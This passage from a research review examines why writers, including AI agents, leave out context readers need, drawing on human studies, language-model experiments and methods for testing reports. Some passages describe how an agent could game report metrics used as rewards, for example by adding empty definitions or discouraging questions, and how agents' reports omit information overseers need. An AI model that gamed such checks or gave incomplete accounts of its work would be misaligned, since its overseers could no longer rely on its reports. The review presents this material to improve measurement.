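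Later results leave the size of the bias uncertain. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports a d of 0.314 for stories about human characters, between the two earlier figures. When the character belonged to the participant's own group, the effect was about as large as Birch and Bloom had found. The bias may be greater in young children. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) tested 230 children aged three to six. The younger children did as well as the older ones on a version of the false belief task that did not require them to set aside their own knowledge.

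Other research disputes the idea that people start from their own point of view and correct it afterwards. In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions to move coloured shapes. Sometimes two shapes fitted the description, one that both speaker and listener knew about and one that only the listener knew about. From the earliest moments, listeners looked more at the shape that both knew about, though their private knowledge of the other shape still had some influence.

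Alexia Galati and Susan Brennan found something similar for speakers in 2010. They had people tell the story of a cartoon three times, twice to the same listener and once to a different one. Speakers used fewer words, mentioned fewer events and gave less detail when retelling the story to someone who had already heard it than when telling it to a new listener. This difference suggests that they didn't shorten the story only because they were tired of it. Speakers also pronounced some of the repeated words less clearly for the listener who had already heard them.

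These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Galati and Brennan's speakers only had to keep track of whether their listener had heard the story. Readers of the story about Vicki were told outright that she was out of the room. Under such conditions, adults make only small errors or adjust almost at once. Newton's tappers also knew that their listeners could not hear the melody, but they had to imagine what the taps sounded like without it, which is much harder. Someone who writes up several hours of work has to remember which of dozens of items the reader has already come across, and also imagine how a sentence reads to someone who hasn't come across them.

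A small average effect in the violin task is therefore weak evidence that reports will be easy to understand. Studies by Hanna and colleagues and by Galati and colleagues give some reason to hope that remedies can work, since they suggest that people can use a fact about their partner's knowledge when that fact is simple and easy to see.

### What hospital interns believed they had handed over

Hospitals provide a natural test, because doctors regularly hand patients to a colleague who was not there during the shift. The colleague may have to make decisions that night based on a few minutes' talk and a written summary.

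In 2010, Vivian Chang and colleagues published a study of paediatric interns, doctors in their first year of training, at the University of Chicago. After a handoff, they asked the departing intern what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, then asked the incoming intern to name it. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. In 60 percent of cases, the departing intern had failed to convey the most important piece of information but believed they had conveyed it. This happened even though both interns could consult the written handoff during the interviews.

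The interns successfully communicated tasks to be done 65 percent of the time and advice about what might happen 69 percent of the time, but general knowledge about the patient only 38 percent of the time. The two interns disagreed about the reasons behind 60 percent of the items. A doctor who knows what to do but not why may be unable to adapt if the patient's condition changes. The interns nevertheless rated the handoffs highly, so the receivers' satisfaction was a poor sign of what they had understood.

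The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much information was lost, because an incoming intern may have heard a fact but not considered it the most important one. That would still be a failure of communication, though a milder one, since a handoff should also convey what matters most. The study covered interns at one hospital and did not examine whether any patient was harmed.

### A required list of contents and read-back

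Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a remedy on a much larger scale. Their 2014 study introduced a handoff programme called I-PASS in the paediatric training programmes of nine hospitals and compared 10,740 admissions before and after. The name is a list of what each handoff must contain:

- Illness severity, or how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary, which covers the events leading to admission, the course of treatment and the plan.
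- Action list, with the tasks that remain and who should do them.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might happen and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points in their own words and asks questions.

The first four items require the speaker to state information they might otherwise take for granted. The patient summary, for example, covers the kind of background knowledge that Chang's interns most often failed to convey. The last item is a form of read-back, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. It restores the feedback that the matchers in the tangram experiment gave when they repeated "putting a shoe on?".

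Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm barely changed, as one would expect if better handoffs were responsible. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so the improvement did not require longer conversations.

The study has no control group of hospitals that went without the programme, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation of handoffs by senior doctors and a campaign to keep people using it. All the parts were tested together, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the list of contents and how much from the read-back.

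For written reports, a list of what to include is easier to adopt than read-back, because the writer can follow it without the reader's help. Researchers have tried such a list with agents. Read-back needs a reader who takes the time to reply with more than "fine, go ahead".

### Evidence that a reader has failed

Another remedy is to tell writers how well their readers understood them. Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher tried this with college students in 1992. The writers described geometric figures, and readers used the descriptions to pick each figure out from a set of similar ones. Half of the writers then learned how well their readers had done, and they improved their descriptions more in revision than the other half did. In a second experiment, writers who had received this feedback on one set of figures also described a new set better.

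The feedback showed the students only how successful their readers had been, not which words had confused them. It still seems to have made the students reconsider what a reader would see in the text. The effect also carried over to new figures, so they had learned more than how to repair particular sentences.

In 1993, Traxler and Gernsbacher had some writers do the reader's task themselves, using other people's descriptions to choose figures. These writers produced the most effective texts. Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer's Descriptive Writing*, tried the same idea with 154 fifth- and ninth-grade pupils. Each child described three tangrams, revised the descriptions a week later and then described three new ones. Before revising, all of them learned which of their descriptions their reader had matched to the right figure. One group received only this feedback. A second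 group also rated other pupils' descriptions, and a third tried to match such descriptions to figures, as the readers had done. The table gives the average number of correct matches out of three.

| What the writers did before revising | Grade | First descriptions | Revised descriptions | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received feedback only | Ninth | 2.17 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| Received feedback only | Fifth | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.68 |
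| Also rated other descriptions | Ninth | 2.23 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Also rated other descriptions | Fifth | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.27 |
| Also did the reader's task | Ninth | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| Also did the reader's task | Fifth | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.26 |

Only the children who did the reader's task improved significantly. Holliway takes this as support for having writers use a text as their readers will. But these children started with the lowest scores in the table, so they had the most room to improve and might have risen somewhat by chance alone. On the new figures, they did about as well as the children who had only rated other descriptions. Holliway also found few differences between the groups' texts that could explain the scores.

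Feedback helped college students, did not clearly help schoolchildren on its own and made no visible difference to Camerer's students. Age may explain part of this, and the kind of feedback probably matters too. Camerer's students learned the correct number for one company and then estimated the number for a different one, where their error might be in the opposite direction. Traxler and Gernsbacher's writers learned how well their own descriptions had worked and could then describe the same figures again.

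The children who did the reader's task improved more when describing new figures than when revising their earlier descriptions, and Holliway thinks the old wording may have held them back. He cites Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who argued that writers keep the existing version of a text "for lack of competition" unless they deliberately think of alternatives. If so, someone reporting on long work may do better to start from a blank page than to edit their notes.

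## Experiments on whether language models allow for what a partner does not know

Researchers can test language models for something like the curse of knowledge by checking whether a model's messages and predictions shift towards information that only the model has. Finding out why they shift is harder, because a model could make the same errors as a person for different reasons. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better on the same tests.

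### Predicting what students find difficult

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to estimate how hard exam questions are for students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each model received the question and its correct answer. Li and colleagues compared the estimates with real students' results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the questions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

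The average correlation was 0.28, with 0.13 for the medical questions and 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The more advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than students found them, and had little trouble answering the questions themselves. Of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

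Li and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to the curse of knowledge. The low difficulty ratings fit this explanation, but the weakest models, which had the least knowledge to set aside, ranked the questions least accurately. Llama 2 7B had a correlation of only 0.04. These models may be bad at the task, so their scores don't refute the explanation. A better test would have the same model also make the estimates without knowing the answers, like Camerer's uninformed students. This is hard to arrange when the model can work out the answers for itself.

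Li and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. When models took the exams as weak students, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging the difficulty estimates across all the roles raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, but Li and colleagues think the gain came only from averaging out noise. Examples of students' mistakes might have improved the imitation, but the prompts included none.

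### Ignoring information in the context

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) includes the comparison that the exam study lacks. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each decision mentioned the person's race and gender and one did not, so they could see what each model decided without that information. They then tested whether instructions could bring a model that had the information closer to that decision.

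The table shows the average distance between the informed and uninformed answers, measured in the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of nearly four.

| What the model received in addition to race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
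| A request to decide as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The same case without them, and a request to consider only that version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave when it did not have the information. The instructions did have some of the intended effect, since they partly reduced the models' preferences for particular groups. Adding an instruction can also change a model's answers for unrelated reasons, so some of the extra distance may not come from a failure to ignore information.

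Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which saw nothing else of the conversation. When the copy did not know the person's race or gender, the models mostly adopted its answer. Their decisions then came closer to those made without that information than they had under any instruction.

The models were less reliable when they wrote the prompt for the copy themselves. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to disregard race and gender, it never explicitly mentioned them, but it often left in pronouns that revealed the gender. Sometimes a model described the case but left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. This resembles an agent writing "R07" to a requester who has never seen the index. The reader was another copy of the writer, so familiarity with the reader's general knowledge was evidently not enough to prevent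 these omissions.

### Guiding a partner who sees less

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, tested whether an informed leader could guide a follower through a simulated home. The follower had to reach an object such as an apple but could see only up to two metres in front of it. The leader had a list of objects with their coordinates. In one failed attempt, the leader told the follower that the apple was directly to its left. This was true from the leader's starting position, but the follower was facing another way and walked into a wall.

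The leader perceived the target in 35 of 100 tasks, but the pair succeeded in only 17. Baek and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the workable plans failed solely because of poor communication. This is doubtful because, in the same study, a single agent with full sight and nobody to instruct succeeded in only 16 tasks. Poor navigation could therefore account for much of the gap. A follower working alone succeeded in 11, so the leader may have helped somewhat, although a difference of six tasks could be chance.

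The main remedy was to let the follower ask questions. For example, if it could not see a table the leader had mentioned, it could ask where the table was, and the leader could give directions from the follower's position. The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful attempts and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both. More instructions evidently did not make up for missing feedback, but these figures do not show how the same tasks would go if the follower could not ask. Questions may have been more common in attempts that were already going well.

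Baek and colleagues also reran failed tasks with a limit of 60 steps instead of 30. The follower completed seven of them, but six took fewer than 30 steps, so the second try seems to have mattered more than the higher limit.

The follower may also have known more than it was supposed to. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles in a single context that contained everything the leader knew. It was instructed to keep this information from the follower, but Christian and Mazor's results give reason to doubt that such an instruction works.

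### Naming the same things repeatedly

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram experiment to pictures of baskets and typed messages. A director described 12 baskets so that a matcher could put them in order, and each pair did this four times. Either a person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each role, and the experiment included every combination.

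| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | Model | 22 | −1.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Model | Model | 18 | −5.3 |
| Model | Person | 17 | −15.3 |

Pairs of people started at 80 percent and passed 90 percent by the fourth round, while their descriptions got shorter. Pairs of models started at 90 percent but used about three times as many words as people, and their descriptions did not get shorter. When the model directed a person, it kept adding new words to its descriptions in later rounds and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some matchers asked it to clarify at first and then gave up.

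The model in the basket experiment usually explained too much, so the experiment does not show that models overestimate what their partners know. An agent that writes "v4b" makes the opposite error by explaining too little, but both errors could come from failing to keep track of what a partner has already understood.

The results may also depend on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 ran without step-by-step reasoning to keep the conversation quick. In follow-up tests with medium reasoning effort, pairs of models scored 92, 92, 100 and 92 percent over the four rounds. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these scores because accuracy did not rise steadily, but accuracy that starts at 92 percent has little room to rise. Each follow-up condition had only one or two runs, and none included people.

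A high score does not prove that partners have adapted to each other. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models work out which photographs they shared. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6, but it used about 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. GPT-4.1 also gained points by echoing its partner's choices when both happened to have the same correct answers.

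Models can develop shared names under some conditions. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which partners took turns naming tangrams over 50 rounds and learned after each guess whether it was right. Pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, as did pairs of people. Pairs of one person and one model did poorly, even when the researchers told the model to write concisely, as a person would. Names that work between models may therefore be of little use to people, which could matter when a main agent passes on its subagents' results.

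Models also have trouble understanding names that other people have agreed on. Wang and colleagues gave seven models transcripts of ten human pairs playing a matching game with baskets and dogs. The people had made no errors, but the models' best average accuracy for any round was 76.5 percent, and reading more rounds did not consistently help. When GPT-4o received all four rounds at once, its accuracy on the last round of baskets fell by 26 points. It identified dogs much better when it received one description at a time, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping track of a long conversation.

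### Asking the user or guessing

A writer who is unsure what a partner knows or wants can ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) took human conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message. The model's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Instructing the model to use more of these raised the share of its emotional support messages with follow-up questions from 11 to 42 percent, above the human rate of 28 percent. The model still often asked at different points from the human experts.

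Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters favour, may be partly responsible. In the same study, it made models less likely to ask a question when a person would have, while training on example conversations had no such effect. In one preference dataset, 18 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14 percent of the preferred ones.

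*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) then examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users clarified in 6 percent of their turns and models in 2 percent. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as models did. People who played the assistant in another dataset clarified just as rarely as the models, so the models' rate is not necessarily too low. But the users they helped corrected a misunderstanding in only 3 percent of turns, compared with 18 percent for users of chatbots. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

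Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which models should respond to with a question and the rest of which they should answer. Models almost always answered when no question was necessary, but asked an appropriate question in only about 2 percent of the other cases. The unaided models averaged 23 percent overall. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved to 54 percent when a separate predictor told it when to ask and what kind of question to ask. This result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because similar predictors had selected the requests for the test. Still, it suggests that the model could ask questions and mainly needed to be told when.

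These studies are indirect evidence about reports, because the model in these conversations usually lacked information about what the user wanted, while an agent writes a report for a user who lacks information about the agent's work. The studies show that models often proceed without checking what they and their partner both know.

### Three explanations

A model might use an unexplained label because it cannot represent what the reader does not know, or because it can represent this but does not use it when writing. It might also repeat words from its context, whoever the reader is, because words already in the context are more likely to appear again. These explanations predict different results in three tests.

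| Explanation | Asking the model what the reader has seen | Reminding it of what the reader has not seen | Replacing labels in its notes with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot represent the reader's ignorance | Wrong answers | Little improvement | Other information gaps appear |
| It can, but does not use this | Right answers | Clear improvement | Other information gaps appear |
| It repeats words from its context | Right or wrong answers | Little improvement | Far fewer information gaps |

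The best evidence on the first two comes from stories about people who lack some piece of information. Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour, and a shopper puts it in a basket without opening it. A model might be asked whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and then whether the shopper will pay for it or complain. *SimpleToM* (2024) found that leading models were generally good at saying what a character is aware of, but did not reliably use the answer when predicting or judging behaviour.

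Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured this difference on the same stories. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4 percent of the questions about mental states, but only 28.9 percent of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent, so the model seems to have predicted, more often than not, that characters would act on facts they did not know. This is the clearest case in these experiments of something like the curse of knowledge.

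A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score on behaviour to 63.2 percent. This suggests that the model can represent a character's ignorance but does not use that representation, at least for one fact in a short story. However, the reminder supplied a step of the reasoning, and Saxena and colleagues point out that such an improvement does not prove the model already had everything it needed. On a test that follows characters' changing mental states over several scenes, Llama's score rose only from 19.7 to 32.6 percent when it was given worked examples. Reporting on long work is more like this task, and an agent may be unable to do it.

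Repetition probably also plays some part. In the basket experiment, models acting as matchers often repeated the director's whole description and brought back terms from earlier rounds. But models directing people kept changing their wording, which repetition does not predict. Repetition also does not easily explain Christian and Mazor's results, because their models only had to answer yes or no. Jiang and colleagues found that many coined labels first appear in an agent's notes, but this fits two of the explanations equally well. An agent may repeat a label automatically, or it may choose the label because it is convenient and fail to consider the reader.

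Jiang and colleagues also found that a general notice about the reader did not help, while specific requirements for the report did. This may not count against the idea that models merely fail to use what they can represent, because the reminder in the story test was more specific than the notice: it was about one belief of one character.

A direct test would be to have an agent write a report, then ask it whether the requester had already seen each term in it. If the agent correctly identified the unexplained labels as new to the requester, an inability to judge what the requester knows could not be why it left them unexplained. The experimenter could then replace those labels with descriptions in the agent's notes and have it write the report again. This would show how much of the problem came from repeating labels in the notes.

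## Ways to measure whether a reader without the context can use a report

Testing whether a report is intelligible requires a reader who does not know what the agent knows. Most established ways of scoring a text do not involve such a reader.

### Why common measures miss information gaps

Readability formulas score a text by surface features such as the length of its words and sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, for example, estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

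grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, on which a higher grade means harder text, can rise when a writer replaces an unexplained label with what it means. The sentence "v4b gains 3 percent in ordinary months and loses 2 percent in December" has a grade of 10.4, if "v4b" counts as one word of three syllables. Replacing "v4b" with "free delivery on orders above 40 euros" raises the grade to 12.9.

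Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated with the ratings at only 0.16, and the best formula reached 0.37. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained that it was a very serious lung disease. People found it easy, but most formulas put it at college level or higher, probably because they count long medical words as difficult even when the text explains them.

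Language models' ratings came closer to people's, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models' ratings matched human judgements best across five collections of texts. In that study, people most often cited vocabulary as the reason an explanation was easy or hard to read, but they also considered its topic and whether it gave examples. However, these texts were meant to be read on their own. A model's rating of an agent's report can't account for which names the requester already knows unless the model is given the requester's context.

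Faithfulness checks also miss information gaps, because a sentence like the one about v4b can be faithful without being intelligible. For example, Jiang and colleagues give their checker model the report and the work record, and it checks for factual errors and omitted key results but not for unexplained names.

A grader who has seen the record can look up "v4b" there. Telling a model to disregard the record may not help much, since Christian and Mazor's models could not ignore information on request. Graders with the record can also misjudge whether a report is faithful to it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether agents' logs supported 99 claims in their reports. It accepted 67 percent of them, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36 percent. This experiment tested whether the logs supported the claims, so it does not show how many information gaps a grader overlooks.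 To test that directly, one grader could judge the same reports with and without the record.

### Decontextualization

Jiang and colleagues instead use a reader model from research on making excerpts understandable outside their source. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence from a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the football World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". To stand alone, the sentence has to name the team and the tournament. By the paper's definition, a rewritten sentence must be understandable without the surrounding text and true under the same conditions as the original in its context.

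Choi and colleagues did not specify what the reader knows, and their annotators made different assumptions. One replaced "the competition" with "the American Baking Competition", while another added that this was a reality television series. Even experts agreed only moderately on whether a sentence could be rewritten at all, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

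In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) studied how to rewrite excerpts from scientific papers so that they can be understood on their own. Five researchers needed about five minutes per excerpt, compared with a minute and a half for a Wikipedia sentence, partly because the explanation of one term often contained other unfamiliar terms. Newman and colleagues therefore divided the task into three steps: write down the questions a reader would have, find the answers in the paper, and rewrite the excerpt. Two participants who started without these steps lost track of what needed explaining and left acronyms or references unexplained.

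Language models had the most trouble with the first two steps. Their best score for adding the same words as people did was 0.146, but it rose to 0.527 when people supplied the questions and answers and the model only had to do the rewriting. An agent may likewise be able to write a good explanation once it has identified what needs explaining.

### How the reader model works

Jiang and colleagues keep the questions and answers but use them to test a report instead of rewriting it. They also replace Choi and colleagues' empty context with the requester context. The reader model, Gemini 3 Flash, works as follows:

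1. It receives the requester's files, the conversation so far and the new report. The prompt says that it wrote the requests and knows the common terms of the field, but has not seen the agent's work.
2. It reads at a normal pace and lists the questions it would need answered to understand the report. Each question concerns a definition, a reference or missing background, and is tied to a span, a few words copied from the report. Requests for more detail, such as how exactly a figure was computed, are not allowed.
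3. A program adds a question about every identifier that appears in the report and the private context but nowhere in the requester context. It removes questions about file names, since the requester can open the files.
4. In a second call, the model looks for each answer in the text around the span, then in the rest of the report, and then in the requester context. It may not use its own knowledge, and has to quote a sentence that supports the answer.
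5. Every question without a quoted answer counts as an information gap.

In the first call, the model also copies the sentence that best answers the requester's latest message, if there is one. A program determines the report's language from its characters. The report fails if it has an information gap, is in the wrong language or doesn't answer the request.

To see how this works, suppose that the shop owner has written: "Would free delivery above 40 euros pay off? Last year's orders are in orders.csv. P2 means a parcel over 5 kilos." The agent reports:

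"Yes, except in December. v4b raised simulated profit by 3 percent in ordinary months but lost 2 percent in December because of P2 orders. The March fix removes the loss. Monthly figures are in summary.md."

| Span | Question | Quoted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "v4b" | What does v4b refer to? | None | Information gap |
| "P2 orders" | What is a P2 order? | "P2 means a parcel over 5 kilos", from the owner's message | Answered |
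| "The March fix" | Which fix is this? | None | Information gap |
| "summary.md" | What is this file? | Not needed | Question removed |

The report answers the request with "Yes, except in December", and its language is right, but it fails because it doesn't explain v4b or the March fix. The owner could probably guess that v4b is the delivery scheme, but has no way to work out what the March fix is, and the fix might change the decision. The reader model counts both gaps equally, even though the second matters more.

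### How well the reader model agrees with people

Jiang and colleagues tested the reader model on 300 reports. Five annotators from different research fields read each conversation from the beginning, seeing only what the requester had seen, and marked each report as readable or failed. A report that only needed some added information also counted as failed. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.63.

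The majority failed 191 reports and passed 109. The reader model failed 171 of the 191, but also 34 of the 109. Its accuracy was therefore 82 percent. Two raters who failed as many reports as the model and the majority did, but at random, would agree on about 55 percent, so the kappa is

(0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60

Agreement between each annotator and the majority of the other four ranged from a kappa of 0.57 to 0.68. The reader model is therefore about as reliable as one of the annotators who agreed less with the others. It is better suited to comparing large sets of reports than to judging a single one.

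The majority failed 26 percent of reports in which the model found no gap, 71 percent of those with one gap and 94 percent of those with two or more. These shares imply that 22 of the model's 34 false alarms were reports with a single gap. Someone using the reader model to decide which reports to send back could therefore look at those with one gap and return those with two or more.

The model is less accurate at locating the gaps in a report. Of the gaps it flagged, 68 percent were in places at least one annotator had marked, and it flagged 61 percent of the places a majority had marked. Annotators took a median of 85 seconds to read reports that most of them failed and 50 seconds to read reports that most of them passed. Gaps may have slowed them down, but the failed reports may also have been longer.

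An important weakness of the validation is that the annotators marked only what stopped them, so it misses expressions they misunderstood without noticing. If a requester takes "the second run" to mean their own second attempt, neither the requester nor the reader model will flag the phrase. The hospital interns who rated their handoffs highly had a similar problem.

### Other instruments

Researchers have other ways to test what a reader gets from a report. These tests measure different things, and a writer could improve the score on any of them without helping the reader. This matters especially when developers use a measure as a training reward.

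| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses | How a writer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Names and references that nobody explained to the requester | False statements and unnoticed misreadings | Leave out whatever is hard to explain, or add empty definitions |
| Questions about the work | Missing results and explanations too thin to use | Labels that a reader can copy into an answer without understanding them | Fill the report with details from the log |
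| Success at a later task | Missing information that the next worker needs | Gaps that the worker can fill by searching the files | Give exact instructions without reasons |
| Prediction of the agent's results | Explanations that the reader cannot apply to a new case | Isolated facts and warnings | List the results that the test is likely to ask about |
| Requests for clarification | Gaps that the reader notices and cares about | Misreadings, and gaps that a busy reader ignores | Sound certain, or discourage questions |
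| Human reading time | Passages that slow the reader down | Skimming and quick misunderstandings | Make the report shorter, whatever it loses |

The reader model also has loopholes. It ignores file names, so an agent could write "see v4b.md" instead of explaining v4b. The agent could also write "v4b is the revised version of v4a", which gives the model a sentence to quote but doesn't tell the owner what was revised.

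In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents' reports with 4,799 questions about 37 programming tasks, on topics such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A model scored 52.0 percent when it answered from the user's instructions and the agents' reports, and 92.7 percent when it had the full context of the work. The agents scored 93.6 percent when asked directly. An overseer could therefore have learned most of the missing information by asking the agents, but would have had to know what to ask.

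When two people examined a sample of the missing information, they attributed more than half of the gap to points that the report mentioned without enough detail. For example, one agent wrote that it had run a test with a "fake psql", but did not identify the two test scripts it had created or say what each was for. Adding a bare mention of such points did not improve the answers, but adding evidence from the record raised the score by 19 percentage points over the bare mention. That evidence was chosen to match the correct answers, so an agent writing a report without those answers would probably gain less.

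This method favours long, detailed reports. When the model could read everything the terminal displayed, its score rose to 73.6 percent, but that text was almost four times as long as the reports. A language model wrote the questions from the log, so they may also favour reports that give exact names. The gap was still 37 points for a sample of questions that did not depend on literal details, and 36 points for questions that two models rated as relevant to supervision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a simpler test, in which a model reconstructed the types of actions in the log from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, but few people who request a report want it to mention every action.

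Giving the reader a follow-up task tests whether they can act on the information in a report. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had another agent continue. The second agent received the files, either alone or with the log, a summary or structured notes. When both agents were the same model, the second solved 46.4 percent of tasks with only the files and 50.8 percent with structured notes, a difference that could be due to chance. But the notes reduced the median number of actions and tool outputs from 99 to 55. The success rate did not reflect most of the benefit, partly because a capable successor can rediscover what a report leaves out, and partly because the first agent had already solved the task in 61 of the 181 cases, so its successor only had to avoid breaking anything.

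*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recommends measuring partial progress and including a condition in which nothing is handed over. It also points out that a writer may leave out an observation because its importance is not yet clear. A report can be intelligible and still lack an observation the next worker needs, and a later task may reveal the omission.

Prediction is a stricter test of whether the reader understood an explanation. The shop owner could read that free delivery loses money in December because heavy parcels are expensive to send, and then predict the simulated profit for a month with many heavy orders. The experimenter would compare this prediction with the agent's result and with what the owner predicts without the report. A later section covers an experiment of this kind, in which a weaker model uses a stronger model's summary to translate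 new phrases.

Requests for clarification are easy to count in logs but hard to interpret. In Zeng and colleagues' basket experiment, some people stopped asking the model for clarification even though they were still doing badly. An overseer who asks many questions may be confused, or may have understood enough to become interested.

Reading time can indicate how hard a text is to read without relying on what readers say they understood. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news articles in original and simplified versions. Readability formulas and language models' ratings were poor predictors of how much easier the simplified text was to read. Properties of the words, such as length and predictability in context, were better predictors.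 But the articles could be understood without outside context, and a reader may pass quickly over an unexplained label such as "v4b" because they have given up on understanding it.

### How the choice of reader changes the result

The reader model represents a requester who knows the field, so its results apply only to such readers. Readers can differ in their general knowledge and in how much of the conversation they have seen. Suppose the report on long documents mentions HyDE, R07 and "your second question". The table below compares three readers.

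| Expression | Requester who is an expert | Requester who is new to the field | Outside auditor who is an expert and sees only the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HyDE" | understands | information gap | understands |
| "your second question" | understands | understands | information gap |
| "R07" | information gap | information gap | information gap |

Testing this report with an expert requester would reveal one gap, while testing it with either of the other readers would reveal two. Newman and colleagues saw the same dependence on the reader when a model generated a question about what a ROUGE score was. ROUGE is a standard measure of summaries, so the question was pointless for an expert on summarisation but reasonable for a newcomer. In the eye-tracking experiment, simplification saved native speakers 12 milliseconds per word and second-language readers 32. KC and Budathoki found that the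 best way to write notes for another agent also varied with the model that received them. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) examines this directly by giving different models the same unfinished work.

Writing every report for the least informed reader would give other readers background they don't need. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a claim should include only as much context as it needs to stand alone. People often welcome brief additions. When Choi and colleagues showed people two versions of an answer, 730 judgements favoured the sentence with added context, 426 favoured the original, and 364 had no preference. But preferences varied widely, and people liked the added context less when it was unrelated to their question. A report for both the requester and an auditor could put background in a separate section that the requester can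 skip.

Language models may be poor substitutes for newcomers. In Li and colleagues' exam study, models told to act as weak students still answered almost as well as before, so a model told that it has never heard of HyDE may still fail to ask about it. Requiring a quotation with each answer does not solve this, because the rule applies only after the model has asked a question. Testing whether newcomers can use a report requires either real people or a list of terms that the program always asks about.

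### A minimal test protocol

No single instrument covers both intelligibility and what the reader needs to know. A developer or auditor could combine several of them in a fairly small test:

1. Collect about 100 reports from many separate sessions. For each one, save the requester context and the work record.
2. Describe the intended reader, including what they know about the field and which messages and files they have seen.
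3. Run the reader model with only the requester context and the report. Record the information gaps, and whether the report answers the request in the right language.
4. Before reading the report, write three questions for each task that the requester must answer to decide what to do next. Have fresh readers answer them with the requester context alone, with the report added, or with the full work record. Require answers in plain words, so that copying "v4b" earns nothing.
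5. Have a separate grader check the report against the work record for errors and omissions.
6. Ask at least three people who match the description to judge 30 of the reports and answer the same questions. They should not know which agent wrote which report, and nobody should read two versions of the same report.
7. Publish each score separately, along with the length of the reports.

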